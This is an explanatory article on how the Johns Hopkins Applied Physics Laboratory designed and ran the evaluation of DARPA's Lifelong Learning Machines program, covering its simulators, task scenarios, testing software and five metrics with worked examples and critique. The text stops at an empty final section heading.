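# How the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory evaluated DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines

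## The DARPA program and APL's part in it

Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US Department of Defense. DARPA paid universities, companies and national laboratories to build AI systems that keep learning after deployment without losing the skills they already have. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), in Laurel, Maryland, was the program's test-and-evaluation partner. APL's staff worked with the research teams to define lifelong learning, decide how to test for it, and express the results in five metrics that apply both to systems that drive a simulated car and to systems that play strategy games. Two documents describe most of that work. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (2022) is a specification whose first author is Alexander New of APL. *A Domain-Agnostic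 Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023), by Baker, New and colleagues, is a longer paper that includes results from five teams.

### Catastrophic forgetting and the aims of L2M

A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights. Training it on something new changes those same weights, which can badly degrade older skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Baker and colleagues cite papers on it from as early as 1989.

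Teledyne Scientific built one of the L2M systems, a simulated drone that recognizes objects on the ground. In an early evaluation, the drone had to learn to recognize emergency vehicles (fire trucks, ambulances and police cars) from heights of 10, 20 and 30 meters. It trained once at each height, and the order was shuffled between runs. Teledyne's final report, *Adaptive Learning Through Active Neuromodulation (ALAN)* (Aguilar-Simon, Brna and colleagues, 2022), states that after learning more, the drone did 17.5 percent worse, on average, at what it had already learned. Training at one height also made its first attempts at another height about 1.2 times as good. Both figures come from the same three runs.

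The usual remedy is to retrain the system on old and new data together. In slides for DARPA's workshop *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021), HRL Laboratories, another of the teams, showed that this is slow for a self-driving car. The car logs the events that led up to a surprise. Its makers then retrain the base model in the cloud, check that it has kept every core capability, and send out a software update several weeks later. Hava Siegelmann, L2M's first program manager, had complained in 2017 that taking a system out of service to retrain it was "just not scalable".

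Siegelmann's remark comes from the program's first announcement, DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (16 March 2017). DARPA planned a four-year program with two technical areas. The first covered complete learning systems and their components, along with ways to monitor a system's behavior, limit how far it could adapt, and intervene when necessary. The second covered learning in living organisms, in the hope that engineers could use some of the same mechanisms.

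Baker and colleagues write that L2M began in 2018, which matches DARPA's own documents if "began" refers to the research and not the announcement. DARPA issued the formal call for proposals on 12 April 2017, as Mishory (2017) reported in *DARPA solicits information for new lifelong machine learning program*. An award notice in SAM Daily's *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)* (2018) is dated 30 January 2018, and Teledyne's contract ran from 23 March 2018 to 31 March 2022. The teams were at work by 3 May 2018, when DARPA published *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018). Their ideas then ranged widely and included a Tufts University study of how salamanders regenerate, aimed at developing robots that could alter their own structure. A year later, DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019) reported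 30 funded groups.

The work had two phases. Teledyne's Phase 1 was split into 1a and 1b, and each ended with a demonstration. For example, the drone learned to recognize vans from the air, then flew back to show that it could still recognize sedans. In Phase 2, Aguilar-Simon and colleagues write, the emphasis moved from demonstrating capabilities to measuring performance. Ted Senator had become program manager by October 2021, well into that phase. DARPA's *L2M* page now lists the program as complete.

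### Five systems with nothing in common to score

In Phase 2, the research was divided among five system groups, each named after the organization that led it. The University of Pennsylvania's group worked on a household robot that looks for objects, and Teledyne's worked on the drone. HRL's group taught a system to drive cars and motorcycles in traffic. Argonne National Laboratory's group worked on exploring open terrain, and SRI International's worked on the strategy game StarCraft II. Most groups combined several institutions. Teledyne's, for example, included the University of California's Irvine and San Diego campuses and the Missouri University of Science and Technology.

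This variety was deliberate, since DARPA wanted to see lifelong learning in many settings, but it made the results hard for the testers to compare. Teledyne counted how often its drone identified an object correctly. HRL's driver earned points for getting closer to its destination and lost them for collisions. A rise of ten in one score can't be converted into an equivalent rise in the other. The systems also differed in how their tasks related to one another and in how long they had to keep learning.

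APL got around this by comparing a system's score on a task only with other scores on the same task. For example, it compared a system's driving score after the system had learned something else with its earlier driving score, or with the score of a copy that had learned only driving. The result is a ratio or a difference, and the same calculation works for drones and for StarCraft.

Baker and colleagues treated each system as a black box, calculating its scores from its performance without considering how it was built. They wanted to track progress over the program and find out where each system was strong or weak. They were not trying to find the "best" system, because each environment called for a different way of learning. The scores were therefore not meant for ranking the five teams. For example, learning one of the drone's tasks may have helped more with its other tasks than was the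 case for the driver.

### The vocabulary of a test

Two working groups of APL staff and research team members drew up the common rules, one for definitions and scenarios and one for metrics. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* illustrates the resulting terms with tennis and badminton, and the rest of the evaluation depends on those terms.

Suppose a system has to learn both sports. Each sport is a *task*, a capability that someone can score. Tennis on a different surface would be a *variant* of the task if the change were large enough to require separate learning. One game is a *learning experience*, the smallest unit of practice the system can learn from, and a run of tennis games is a *learning block*. The testers run an *evaluation block* before and after the learning block, with learning switched off, to test the system on both sports, including the one it has not yet practiced.

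The system then trains on a block of badminton and is evaluated again. If it has got worse at tennis, learning badminton has caused forgetting. If it had already improved at badminton after the tennis block, before playing any badminton, then something it learned from tennis helped with badminton. The whole sequence, from the system's ready-to-deploy state to the last evaluation, is one *lifetime*. Testers need many lifetimes, with the tasks in different orders, because luck and task order both affect the outcome.

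The baseline is the *single-task expert*, a copy of the system that plays only badminton (or only tennis) for the same number of games. Despite its name, it need not be good at the game.

### Three conditions

The working definition of lifelong learning has three parts, which Baker and colleagues call necessary and sufficient:

- **Continuous learning.** The system learns a changing stream of tasks, some new and some recurring, and keeps consolidating what it learns in spite of noise and irrelevant information.
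- **Transfer and adaptation.** As it goes on, it does better on average at the next task it meets, whether new or familiar, and it holds its performance when the current task changes quickly.
- **Scalability.** It can keep learning for an arbitrarily long lifetime with limited memory, time and other resources.

APL and the teams dropped the idea of a single score early on because a system can meet one condition and fail another.

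The names of the conditions changed between the two documents. The 2022 specification called the first "Continual Learning" and the third "Sustainability". DARPA's 2021 workshop notice called the third "mission life sustainability", and the 2023 paper still refers at one point to the sustainability metrics. Baker and colleagues remark that researchers had long used "continual learning" loosely for two narrower problems, which may be why they avoided it. They don't indicate why they chose "scalability", and the tests covered less than that name implies, because they chose not to measure how much computing the systems used and relied on comparison with the single-task expert as a stand-in.

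One of DARPA's original aims, set out in its 2017 announcement, was for systems to learn within limits they cannot override. None of the three conditions mentions such limits, and none of the five metrics measures them. HRL's slides list a measure for adapting safely to new tasks, called "Learn Burn", but it did not become part of the common set.

### Who ran the tests

The teams ran the experiments themselves. Teledyne's report describes the procedure in the most detail. Its engineers put their own system through each lifetime on their own computers and recorded the results with APL's logging software. They then sent the logs to APL, which calculated the official metrics. Teledyne also had APL's metrics program, so it could calculate its scores in advance. In the 2023 paper's case studies, HRL's group likewise collected its own single-task-expert runs, and Pennsylvania's group ran its own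 experiments.

The labels M12, M15 and M18 in the published results stand for months 12, 15 and 18 of Phase 2, when evaluations took place. Teledyne also took part in an evaluation at month 9, which produced the forgetting example above. Baker and colleagues use the same labels for versions of a system, so an "M15 agent" is the system as it stood at the month-15 evaluation. Scores from different months are not always directly comparable, because the tests grew harder over time and Teledyne switched its raw score from accuracy to precision between months 12 and 15. It made the switch because accuracy had come too close to its ceiling to give sensible metrics.

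### How independent was APL?

Aguilar-Simon and colleagues call APL "the independent test and evaluation partner for the program". That is fair in the sense that APL built none of the five systems and did the official calculations. But the teams helped to write the metrics, ran the lifetimes, and are among the authors of the paper that reports the outcome. Five of its 47 authors give APL as their affiliation, and the other 42 include all the researchers who presented the Teledyne, HRL, Argonne and SRI systems at DARPA's workshop.

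The teams also had an interest in scoring well. DARPA set target values for the metrics, and Teledyne reported which targets its system exceeded. Before month 18, the company worked specifically on the metric for forgetting, with the stated goal of meeting the targets for all five metrics. This was not improper, but the test was not blind, because Teledyne tuned its system to a measure it had helped design.

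APL's calculations were only as accurate as the logs it received. After the month-12 evaluation, Teledyne found a discrepancy that had affected its evaluation blocks. In the corrected results, its score for whether new learning improves old skills dropped from 1.19, above the threshold of 1, to 0.99. Teledyne reported both the original and corrected figures.

The arrangement was practical because each group worked in its own simulated world, with its own tasks and its own idea of a good performance, and the people building each system were the ones who knew whether a proposed metric made sense there. A laboratory working alone could have written five formulas and then found that two of the teams had no way to produce the numbers. Baker and colleagues also meant the metrics to guide development. Pennsylvania's group used them this way when it dropped one approach after its month-12 results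 showed severe forgetting. Closeness between tester and tested does little harm for that purpose, but it matters much more if someone wants to cite the scores as proof that the systems work.

Two things count in the evaluation's favor. The code for the metrics is public, so anyone with the logs can repeat the calculation. The results also suggest that the teams did not write themselves an easy test, since according to the paper only 3 of 18 tested configurations met the threshold for avoiding forgetting. However, the evaluation lacks a set of lifetimes run by someone other than the developers.

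L2M also funded a research group at Johns Hopkins University itself, led by Professor Joshua Vogelstein, which had its own theory of how to measure lifelong learning. In a talk titled *Lifelong Learning*, Vogelstein, Braverman and colleagues propose measuring "learning efficiency", which compares how well a system does at a task when it can also use data from other tasks with how well it does using only that task's data. This work was separate from APL's. Vogelstein spoke at the 2021 workshop as a researcher in his own right. The 2023 paper has 47 authors, none of whom lists the university proper as an affiliation, though it does cite the group's theory on whether a sequence of tasks is learnable at all. The university's one link to the systems under test was through HRL, whose slides credit "JHU" with one of the eleven components in its driving system, a method for preventing catastrophic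 forgetting.

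## The simulated environments and the task sequences

Baker and colleagues list a simulator and three tasks for each system group:

| System group | Simulator | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | AI Habitat (homes) | Recognize or find seating; plumbing fixtures; large furniture |
| Teledyne | AirSim (drone flight) | Recognize emergency vehicles from low altitude; the same from high altitude; traffic-control equipment from low altitude |
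| HRL | CARLA (road traffic) | Drive a car; ride a motorcycle; ride a motorcycle in the opposite lane |
| Argonne | L2Explorer (open terrain) | Identify targets; navigate despite distractions; forage for particular resources |
| SRI | StarCraft II (strategy game) | Collect resources; defeat large enemies; defeat small enemies |

### What the systems had to do

Pennsylvania's group used AI Habitat with scans of real buildings. For the recognition tests, simulated robots wandered at random through scanned homes and collected images. The system then had to tell apart objects within one category, such as chairs, sofas and cushions in the seating category. For the search tests, the system had to steer the robot to find a given object, such as a sink, in a given home, using color images from a head-mounted camera.

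Teledyne's drone also had to recognize objects, in a world the company built for AirSim. The objects on the ground belonged to two groups, emergency vehicles and traffic-control equipment such as stop signs, with two or three kinds of object in each. Teledyne made variants by changing conditions such as the time of day. The task list treats high and low altitude as separate tasks, although altitude looks like one more condition. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* describes the distinction between a task and a variant as a rule of thumb.

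HRL's system had to drive from one point to another in traffic while keeping to its lane. It learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). Twenty times a second, it gained points for getting closer to its destination and for speeding up within the lane, and lost points for moving away, slowing down or hitting something. The drive ended on arrival, after a collision or when time ran out. The vehicle was either an Audi TT car or a Kawasaki Ninja motorcycle, which differed in weight, drag, wheel friction and steering. The motorcycle's camera also pointed 45 degrees to one side.

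In APL's worked example for CARLA, one complete drive is one learning experience and produces one score, which combines travel time with safe driving. A system may go through tens of thousands to millions of learning experiences in a lifetime.

SRI's group used three StarCraft II "minigames", small maps with a single objective. In one, the system collected minerals. In another, it fought roaches (large enemies), and in the third, it fought zerglings and banelings (small ones). Each minigame had one variant. In the mineral variant, fog hid part of the map, and in the combat variants, enemies appeared in two groups on opposite sides of the map. The score might be the number of enemies defeated or the resources collected. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* gives a range of 0 to 10 for enemies and 0 to 200 for resources.

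Four of SRI's six StarCraft variants were combat tasks with similar rewards. The group expected practice on one to help with the others, even for a system with no components designed for lifelong learning. A good forward-transfer score in StarCraft is therefore weak evidence that such components work, unless an ordinary learner scores lower on the same sequence.

Argonne's tasks involved choosing the right targets, getting past obstacles, heading for landmarks, and gathering objects while avoiding hazards. The group built them in L2Explorer and in Roundworld, its own lighter simulator with simpler objects and images. Running the same algorithm in both let the group see how much the results depended on the simulator.

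### L2Explorer

APL built L2Explorer for testing lifelong learning. In *L2Explorer*, Johnson, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) write that many games offer too few settings to change. They describe the driving and drone simulators CARLA and AirSim as realistic, but say they need a lot of computing and that designing new tasks for them takes time. Randomly generated worlds provide plenty of variety but little control over what changes from one world to the next. L2Explorer is less realistic than CARLA and AirSim, but the tester can set almost everything in it.

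L2Explorer runs on Unity, a commercial game engine. The learning system sees a three-dimensional world in first person and moves by setting its forward and turning speeds. Testers can add a third command for interacting with objects. At each reset, a Python program sends Unity a description of the world in JSON, a plain-text data format, and Unity builds the world from it, so each learning experience can take place in a different world. The score for a learning experience might be the total reward or the time taken to finish.

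The paper prints part of one such file. It describes a map measuring 100 by 100, with blue walls and a blue object close to the starting point. The object is worth 100 points if the system bumps into it or interacts with it, and it disappears only after an interaction. By editing the file, a tester can change:

- the shape, color, position and number of objects, including 3D models of the tester's own;
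- how much each object is worth, whether that is a gain or a loss, and what triggers it;
- the lighting, background and layout of the map;
- how fast the system can move, and whether the objects move too.

The tester can also choose whether the system receives an ordinary color image, a depth image showing how far away things are, or an image that labels each object by class.

Johnson and colleagues designed five initial types of task:

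- *Find Objects*: interact with objects to earn rewards.
- *Get to Goal*: reach a target position.
- *Select Object*: pick the correct object and avoid the wrong ones. The tester can make the rewards a matter of probability.
- *Moving Object*: find objects that move.
- *Scavenger Hunt*: interact with several objects in the right order.

For each task, the designer fixes some settings, changes others to make variants, and lets others vary at random within a variant. In Find Objects, for instance, a new map layout makes a new variant, while the lighting can vary from one episode to the next. The paper also outlines a sequence of variants. In the first, the system earns points for a blue object. The next introduces a red object, for which the system loses points, and another introduces a green object, for which it earns them. The last variant mixes these objects under different conditions.

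### Which tasks are alike?

A transfer score is hard to interpret without some idea of how closely the tasks are related. If learning one task doesn't help with another, the system may be poor at reusing what it knows, or the first task may have taught it nothing relevant to the second. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure similarity between tasks. Johnson and colleagues propose using the distance between the tasks' settings in the JSON files as a stand-in.

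Testers can measure the difference between two colors, for example, by writing each as three numbers, for red, green and blue. The paper gives green as (0, 128, 0). By the usual straight-line formula, a brighter green, (0, 255, 0), is 127 units away and pure blue, (0, 0, 255), is about 285 units away, so changing a target from green to bright green is a smaller step than changing it to blue. Testers can compare the positions of objects in a similar way by dividing the map into squares and noting which ones are occupied.

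The authors warn that even when two tasks look alike to a person, practice at one may not help an algorithm with the other. Tasks that are similar for one algorithm may also not be similar for another. For example, a system that receives only depth images can't see color, so a green target and a blue one of the same shape are identical to it, however far apart their settings are. The distance is useful for ordering tasks, but it doesn't predict how much transfer to expect.

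The 2022 paper shows a standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), learning a simple object-finding task, but it does not run any lifelong-learning methods through a task sequence. Johnson and colleagues describe their test sequences as preliminary and say that lifelong-learning and single-task baselines are still needed. The paper therefore shows that L2Explorer can produce controlled changes, but not that those changes distinguish good lifelong learners from poor ones.

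APL's other environment, Meta Arcade, offers some evidence on similarity. *Meta Arcade* (Staley, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2021) describes 24 simple two-dimensional games, also defined by JSON files. All the games use the same image size, six actions and scoring scale, with a maximum of 100 points. A tester can gradually turn one game into another by changing its settings over a number of episodes. PPO learned 18 of the games from scratch, and five of the other six when training began with easier settings.

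The researchers then trained PPO on three games at once and tested it on four others that they thought might require similar skills. They did this twice, with different games. The earlier training clearly helped with only three of the eight new games. Two of these involved hitting a ball with a paddle, as did some of the training games. The third was Tunneler, which PPO had failed to learn from scratch. Some of the other games were so quick to learn that there was little room for improvement. Still, the researchers could not reliably predict where transfer would occur, even though they had designed the games to overlap. None of the five groups' case studies used Meta Arcade.

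This problem is still open. *AgentCL*, a 2026 paper on language agents (systems that use a language model to carry out tasks), criticizes recent tests of lifelong learning for being designed with too little attention to how the tasks in a sequence relate.

### Condensed and dispersed scenarios

A system's results can depend on the order of its tasks and on how often they change, so Baker and colleagues used two main scenarios. In the *condensed* scenario, each task variant appears once, in a learning block long enough for the system to master it. In the *dispersed* scenario, the system goes through all the variants three times, in a new random order each time, with blocks that are typically a third as long.

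HRL's three tasks had two variants each, six in total. The table shows both scenarios for that case. The figure of 3,000 drives is only an example.

| | Condensed | Dispersed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Times each variant appears | 1 | 3 |
| Learning blocks | 6 | 18 |
| Drives per learning block | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Total drives while learning | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Evaluation blocks | 7 | 19 |

The testers evaluate the system at the start and again after every learning block, so there is one more evaluation block than learning blocks. Both scenarios include the same total amount of practice, so a difference in results should come from how the practice is arranged.

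The condensed scenario tests memory. The system learns the first variant thoroughly, then spends five long blocks on other variants without revisiting the first. In the dispersed scenario, the system returns to each variant twice but has to switch before it has learned much. Because the order is random, a variant may come back immediately or only after ten other blocks. HRL's group was particularly concerned that a strong defense against forgetting could preserve a half-learned skill in this scenario and get in the way when the system returned to it.

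The groups did not all use the same scenarios. HRL's group ran both, and Argonne's results come from the condensed scenario. SRI's group ran the condensed scenario and another that the paper calls "alternating" in one place and "pairwise" in another. Teledyne shuffled its task variants and ran a full evaluation after each one, while Pennsylvania's group used a fixed curriculum. The differences in test sequences, like those in simulators, are a reason not to rank the groups against one another.

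In all these scenarios, the tester decides the sequence in advance. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* notes that a lifelong learner should ideally also be able to choose what to practice and to cope with overlapping tasks. The evaluation tested neither ability.

### How many lifetimes are enough?

The results of a single lifetime depend partly on luck and task order, so the testers average the results of many lifetimes. In reinforcement learning, random events early in training can lead the same program to do well in one run and badly in the next. Six variants can appear in 720 different orders in the condensed scenario and in more than 370 million in the dispersed one.

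Baker and colleagues recommend at least 11 lifetimes. To get a number, they had to decide how far the measured average of a metric could be from its true average, and they allowed an error of one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results spread. They set alpha, the risk of a false alarm, at 0.05 and beta, the risk of missing a real discrepancy, at 0.1. The standard formula for a two-sided test then gives

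n = ((1.96 + 1.28) / k)²

where 1.96 and 1.28 are the values that correspond to those two risks, and k is the permitted error in standard deviations. With k = 1, n is about 10.5, which rounds up to 11. Halving the permitted error would require about four times as many lifetimes.

The authors call 11 lifetimes a likely underestimate. The calculation assumes that a metric's values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. It also measures error in standard deviations, so it requires no more lifetimes for an erratic system than for a steady one, even though 11 lifetimes give a less precise estimate of the erratic system's average because its standard deviation is larger.

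The number of lifetimes varied between groups. HRL's group ran 33 condensed lifetimes and 30 dispersed ones, and trained ten single-task experts for each task. SRI's group averaged its pairwise results over 12 lifetimes. For Pennsylvania's search robot, the published averages, standard deviations and test statistics imply 12 lifetimes at month 15 and 11 at month 18, but only four at month 12. The group therefore abandoned its month-12 approach on the basis of four lifetimes, although the forgetting was severe enough to be clear even in so small a sample.

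### Software for building and testing learners

APL also wrote software to make such experiments easier to repeat. Johns Hopkins APL's *Lifelong Learning Machines* describes RLBlocks as a framework of building blocks for lifelong learning agents. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with TELLA* (Fendley, Costello and colleagues, 2022) presents TELLA as a tool that takes a reinforcement-learning system through a prescribed sequence of learning and evaluation blocks and records what happens.

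To use TELLA, a researcher writes a small wrapper around the learning system with two main functions. One receives an observation and returns an action, and the other receives the outcome, including the reward, so that the system can learn from it. TELLA handles everything in between and hides the rewards during evaluation blocks. It also limits practice on each variant to a set number of steps or episodes, because comparing two systems means little if one has practiced more. Fendley and colleagues wrapped a standard version of PPO in this way and found that it performed identically to the original.

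A single TELLA command can run several lifetimes. The researcher can set separate random seeds for the learner and the task sequence, according to *tella*, Johns Hopkins APL's public documentation for the software. A seed is a starting number that makes a computer's random choices repeatable, so another laboratory can reproduce a shuffled sequence by using the same seed. TELLA saves the results of each lifetime in a format that APL's metrics program can read.

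TELLA makes some things easier for the learner than they would be after deployment. It signals when a new task begins, provides basic information about the task, and indicates whether the current block is for learning or evaluation. A car driving onto an icy road, for example, would get no signal that conditions had changed. A system can ignore TELLA's signals, and testers have to make sure it does if they want to know whether it can detect a change by itself.

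Fendley and colleagues write that L2M used TELLA for a common evaluation, in which several learning systems faced the same tasks and scenarios. That was a more direct comparison than the five case studies allow, but their paper does not report the scores.

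## How the five metrics are calculated

APL published two Python packages for turning the long list of raw scores from a lifetime into metrics. The first, l2logger, records the scores. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Lifelong Learning Logger (L2Logger)*, the team's program has to call it at least once per experience. l2logger can also check the format of the logs and merge them into one table. The second, l2metrics, calculates the metrics. A team first uses it to store the learning curves of its single-task experts, which are required for two of the five metrics, and then runs it on a lifetime.

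### From raw scores to a common scale

In *Lifelong Learning Metrics*, APL recommends preparing the scores in this order:

1. **Smoothing.** Replace each score in a learning block with an average over neighboring experiences. The averaging window is 100 experiences or 20 percent of the block, whichever is smaller.
2. **Clamping.** For each task variant, pool the scores of the system and its expert and find the 10th and 90th percentiles. Raise anything below the 10th percentile to that value, and lower anything above the 90th to that one.
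3. **Rescaling.** Stretch or shrink the scores so that they run from 1 to 101.

If p10 and p90 are the two percentiles and x is a clamped score, the rescaled score is

1 + 100 × (x − p10) / (p90 − p10)

Suppose the percentiles for a driving task are −50 and 150. A drive that earned 30 points then scores 41. Drives that earned 150 and 200 points both score 101, so clamping hides any improvement above the 90th percentile as well as the occasional outlier.

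The test score for a task is the mean of its scores in an evaluation block. Each metric produces a value for each task or pair of tasks, and the mean of those values is the result for the lifetime. APL prefers the mean to the median because lifetimes are often short, and the mean is often easier to estimate from a few values. If a task has several experts, l2metrics can calculate the metric against each one and average the results.

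APL offers this procedure as an example and does not require it. *Lifelong Learning Metrics (L2Metrics)*, the documentation for the second package, leaves clamping off in its sample settings. The range used for scaling affects the results. In the driving example, a loss of 20 raw points is a loss of 10 on the common scale. If a better expert raised the 90th percentile to 350, the same loss would be a loss of 5, even though the system had not changed.

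### The formulas

The table gives the metrics as Baker and colleagues report them, with the transfer metrics as ratios.

| Metric | Condition it tests | Formula | Threshold | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Performance maintenance (PM) | Continuous learning | Later test score − test score after the task's most recent learning block | 0 | Evaluation blocks after the task's own learning block and after later ones |
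| Forward transfer (FT) | Transfer and adaptation | Test score on an unlearned task after learning another ÷ score before | 1 | Evaluation blocks before and after the other task's first learning block |
| Backward transfer (BT) | Transfer and adaptation | Test score on a learned task after learning another ÷ score before | 1 | Evaluation blocks before and after the other task's learning block |
| Relative performance (RP) | Scalability | System's total score while learning ÷ expert's total over equal experience | 1 | Learning blocks and expert runs |
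| Sample efficiency (SE) | Scalability | (System's peak ÷ expert's peak) × (expert's experiences to peak ÷ system's) | 1 | Learning blocks and expert runs |

The 2022 specification listed RP under transfer and adaptation. Either category makes sense, since a system can outperform the single-task expert only if it has benefited from something other than practice on that task.

A value above the threshold means that the system showed lifelong learning in that respect. Baker and colleagues say the thresholds are based on a standard of perfect memory and no interference between tasks, which they admit can be too harsh. For example, a system fails on PM whether it scores −0.1 or −20.

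### A worked example

Suppose a system learns task A, then task B, then A again. These are its rescaled test scores:

| Evaluation block | Task A | Task B |
|---|---:|---:|
| At the start | 11 | 11 |
| After learning A | 81 | 22 |
| After learning B | 72 | 81 |
| After learning A again | 90 | 75 |

**Forward transfer.** Learning A raised the score on B from 11 to 22 before the system had practiced B, so FT from A to B is 22/11 = 2.0. This lifetime gives no FT from B to A because the system already knew A when it began B. Measuring that would take another lifetime with the order reversed, and the result could be quite different.

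Three tasks in the order A, B, C give three values to average: A to B, A to C and B to C. Baker and colleagues write at one point that they calculate FT for only the first two tasks in a sequence, but their pseudocode calculates it for every pair of an earlier and a later task.

Researchers call FT a "jumpstart" measure because it counts only a head start. If learning A made the system learn B twice as fast from the same starting level, FT would be 1, and only RP or SE could reflect the benefit. APL accepted this limitation because it wanted a single number that worked in every domain, and because comparing the shapes of learning curves could have taken a lot of computing.

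**Backward transfer (BT).** Learning B lowered the score on A from 81 to 72, so BT from B to A is 72/81 = 0.89, which is below the threshold. Testers can calculate BT after every learning block, but under the 2022 definition only the first value for each pair of tasks counts toward the lifetime's score.

Learning A again also lowered the score on B from 81 to 75, which gives a BT from A to B of 0.93. The 2022 definition is not entirely clear on whether this value belongs in the average. BT for the lifetime is 0.91 if A to B and B to A count as separate pairs, and 0.89 if they count as the same pair.

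If followed literally, the pseudocode in the 2023 paper returns 0.93, which matches neither answer. It starts at the second learning block, so it doesn't record that the system has learned A until the next learning block for A, and it leaves out the fall from 81 to 72. In a condensed scenario, where each variant has only one learning block, it would never record the first variant as learned. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who reimplements BT should work from the 2022 definition.

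**Performance maintenance.** After the system learned B, its score on A was 9 points lower than it had been right after practice on A. After it learned A again, its score on B was 6 points lower than right after practice on B. PM is the mean of −9 and −6, or −7.5, so the system fails the test for forgetting. The final score of 90 on task A is the highest in the table, but it doesn't count toward PM, which leaves out evaluations that come right after practice on the same task.

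With only two tasks, PM and BT reflect the same losses, but they differ in longer sequences. BT measures the loss from each new task, while PM measures the total loss since the system last practiced the old one. If a system scores 80 on task A, then 76 after learning B and 72 after learning C, both BT values are about 0.95. PM compares both later scores with the original 80, so the differences are −4 and −8. PM also approaches zero over a very long lifetime if the system reaches its maximum score early and stays there.

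**Relative performance.** Suppose the system averages 66 over all its practice on A, and the expert averages 60 over the same number of experiences. RP for A is 66/60 = 1.10. If one has practiced more than the other, the calculation uses only as many experiences as both have had. RP doesn't require evaluation blocks.

**Sample efficiency.** Suppose the system levels off at 90 on task A after 4,000 experiences, and the expert levels off at 100 after 6,000. The system reaches 0.9 times the expert's level, but the expert needs 1.5 times as many experiences. SE is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which is above the threshold even though the system's final level is lower.

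SE also depends heavily on where a learning curve is taken to level off. The formula uses the highest point of the smoothed curve, which may come long after most of the learning is over. If the expert had reached 99 after 2,000 experiences and then risen slowly to 100 by 6,000, the formula would still use 6,000. Using 2,000 instead would reduce SE from 1.35 to 0.45.

The 2022 specification restricts SE to tasks on which performance has reached a steady level. Baker and colleagues found it hard to tell from noisy curves whether this had happened, and their published results include every run, whether or not the system learned the task. They recommend that future testers set a simple pass mark in each environment to show that the system has learned.

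The transfer scores also depend on the length of the learning blocks. If the block for A had been only a few games long, an FT of 1 would be no evidence of whether the system can transfer what it knows.

### Ratio or contrast

APL first calculated FT and BT as plain ratios, on the assumption that a system would rarely score at or near zero. That turned out to be wrong, and dividing by a tiny number gave enormous results. APL therefore added a second version that uses a contrast. If a is the score after learning and b is the score before,

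contrast = (a − b) / (a + b)

When the two scores are equal, the ratio is 1 and the contrast is 0. The threshold for FT and BT is therefore 0 in the 2022 specification, which uses contrasts, and 1 in the 2023 results, which use ratios. If both scores are positive, the contrast is between −1 and 1.

| Change in test score | Ratio | Contrast |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 to 11 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 50 to 60 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
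| 11 to 22 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 81 to 72 | 0.89 | −0.06 |

The first two rows both show a gain of 10 points, but one ratio is about nine times the other. Starting the scale at 1 instead of 0 prevents division by zero, but it doesn't remove this discrepancy, and it makes the size of a ratio partly arbitrary. On a scale from 101 to 201, the rise from 11 to 22 would become 111 to 122, and FT would drop from 2.0 to 1.10.

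This affects FT most, because a system usually starts near the bottom of the scale on a task it has never practiced. BT starts from a score the system has already raised through practice. The sample report in the l2metrics documentation shows an FT of 12.63 and a BT of 1.08. On the 1–101 scale, a single ratio of 12.63 is possible only if the starting score is 8 or lower.

The mean of several ratios can be above the threshold of 1 even when the gains and losses are evenly matched. If one task's score doubles and another's halves, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their mean is 1.25. The contrasts are 0.33 and −0.33, which average to zero. A large mean FT may also come from one task with a very low starting score. Baker and colleagues nevertheless reported ratios because people find them easier to interpret, which is true of a single ratio but less so of a mean.

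### Performance Recovery

The program's evaluations also tried a metric called Performance Recovery, which was meant to show whether a system gets faster at recovering after a change. The testers took the average score over the last 10 percent of a learning block as the level to regain. They counted how many experiences the system needed to return to that level in its next block on the same task. They then fitted a line to these recovery times and reversed the sign of its slope, so that a positive result meant recovery was getting faster. For example, recovery times of 400, 300 and 200 experiences would give a score of 100.

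Some systems never returned to their old level. For these, the 2022 specification sets the recovery time to one more than the length of the block, so the result depends on when the testers stopped. Even when a system did seem to recover, its scores were often too noisy to show when. Performance Recovery was noisier still, because it measured a trend in these uncertain recovery times. It also needed lifetimes in which the same task came back many times.

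By January 2022, APL had moved the recovery metric to an appendix, saying that it varied a lot and gave the testers little information. The l2metrics package still calculates it. Baker and colleagues hoped to reformulate it, but none of the five remaining metrics measures recovery directly. In the worked example, the climb from 72 back to 90 on task A affects only the learning totals and peaks used for RP and SE.

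The same appendix contains two less developed metrics. Cumulative Gain records whether the learning curve rises, stays flat or falls in each block. Learn Burn, the measure on HRL's slides, is the slope of the curve just after a change divided by the average slope over the lifetime. According to the specification, a value above 1 is a sign of slow learning, which seems backwards, since a steeper rise means faster learning.

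### Computing cost

Baker and colleagues excluded computing requirements from the five metrics and left each group to judge its own, partly because engineers may later be able to reduce the computation a system needs. The requirements would also have been difficult to compare because the groups used different simulators and learning software and spread their training over several machines in different ways.

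APL did try a rough measure called CostOverhead. It is the time a system takes per learning experience in a lifetime with several tasks, divided by the time the single-task expert takes. If the system needs three seconds per experience and the expert needs two, CostOverhead is 1.5. Early versions of the groups' systems scored between 1.27 and 2.53, meaning they took 27% to 153% longer per experience than the single-task experts.

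Baker and colleagues call CostOverhead a crude measure. It doesn't separate learning time from testing time, or the simulator's running time from the learner's. A slow simulator could therefore make a time-consuming learner look efficient, because the simulator's time would make up most of both figures. CostOverhead also doesn't measure how well the system performs.

Because APL's five metrics don't measure computation, a system could score well on all of them by retraining on all its data, old and new, which is the usual remedy for forgetting. Only something like CostOverhead would reveal the extra computation. Vogelstein, Dey and colleagues (2020) argue in *Representation Ensembling for Synergistic Lifelong Learning with Quasilinear Complexity* that a definition of lifelong learning has to include limits on computation to rule out this kind of retraining.

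### Two other ways to keep score

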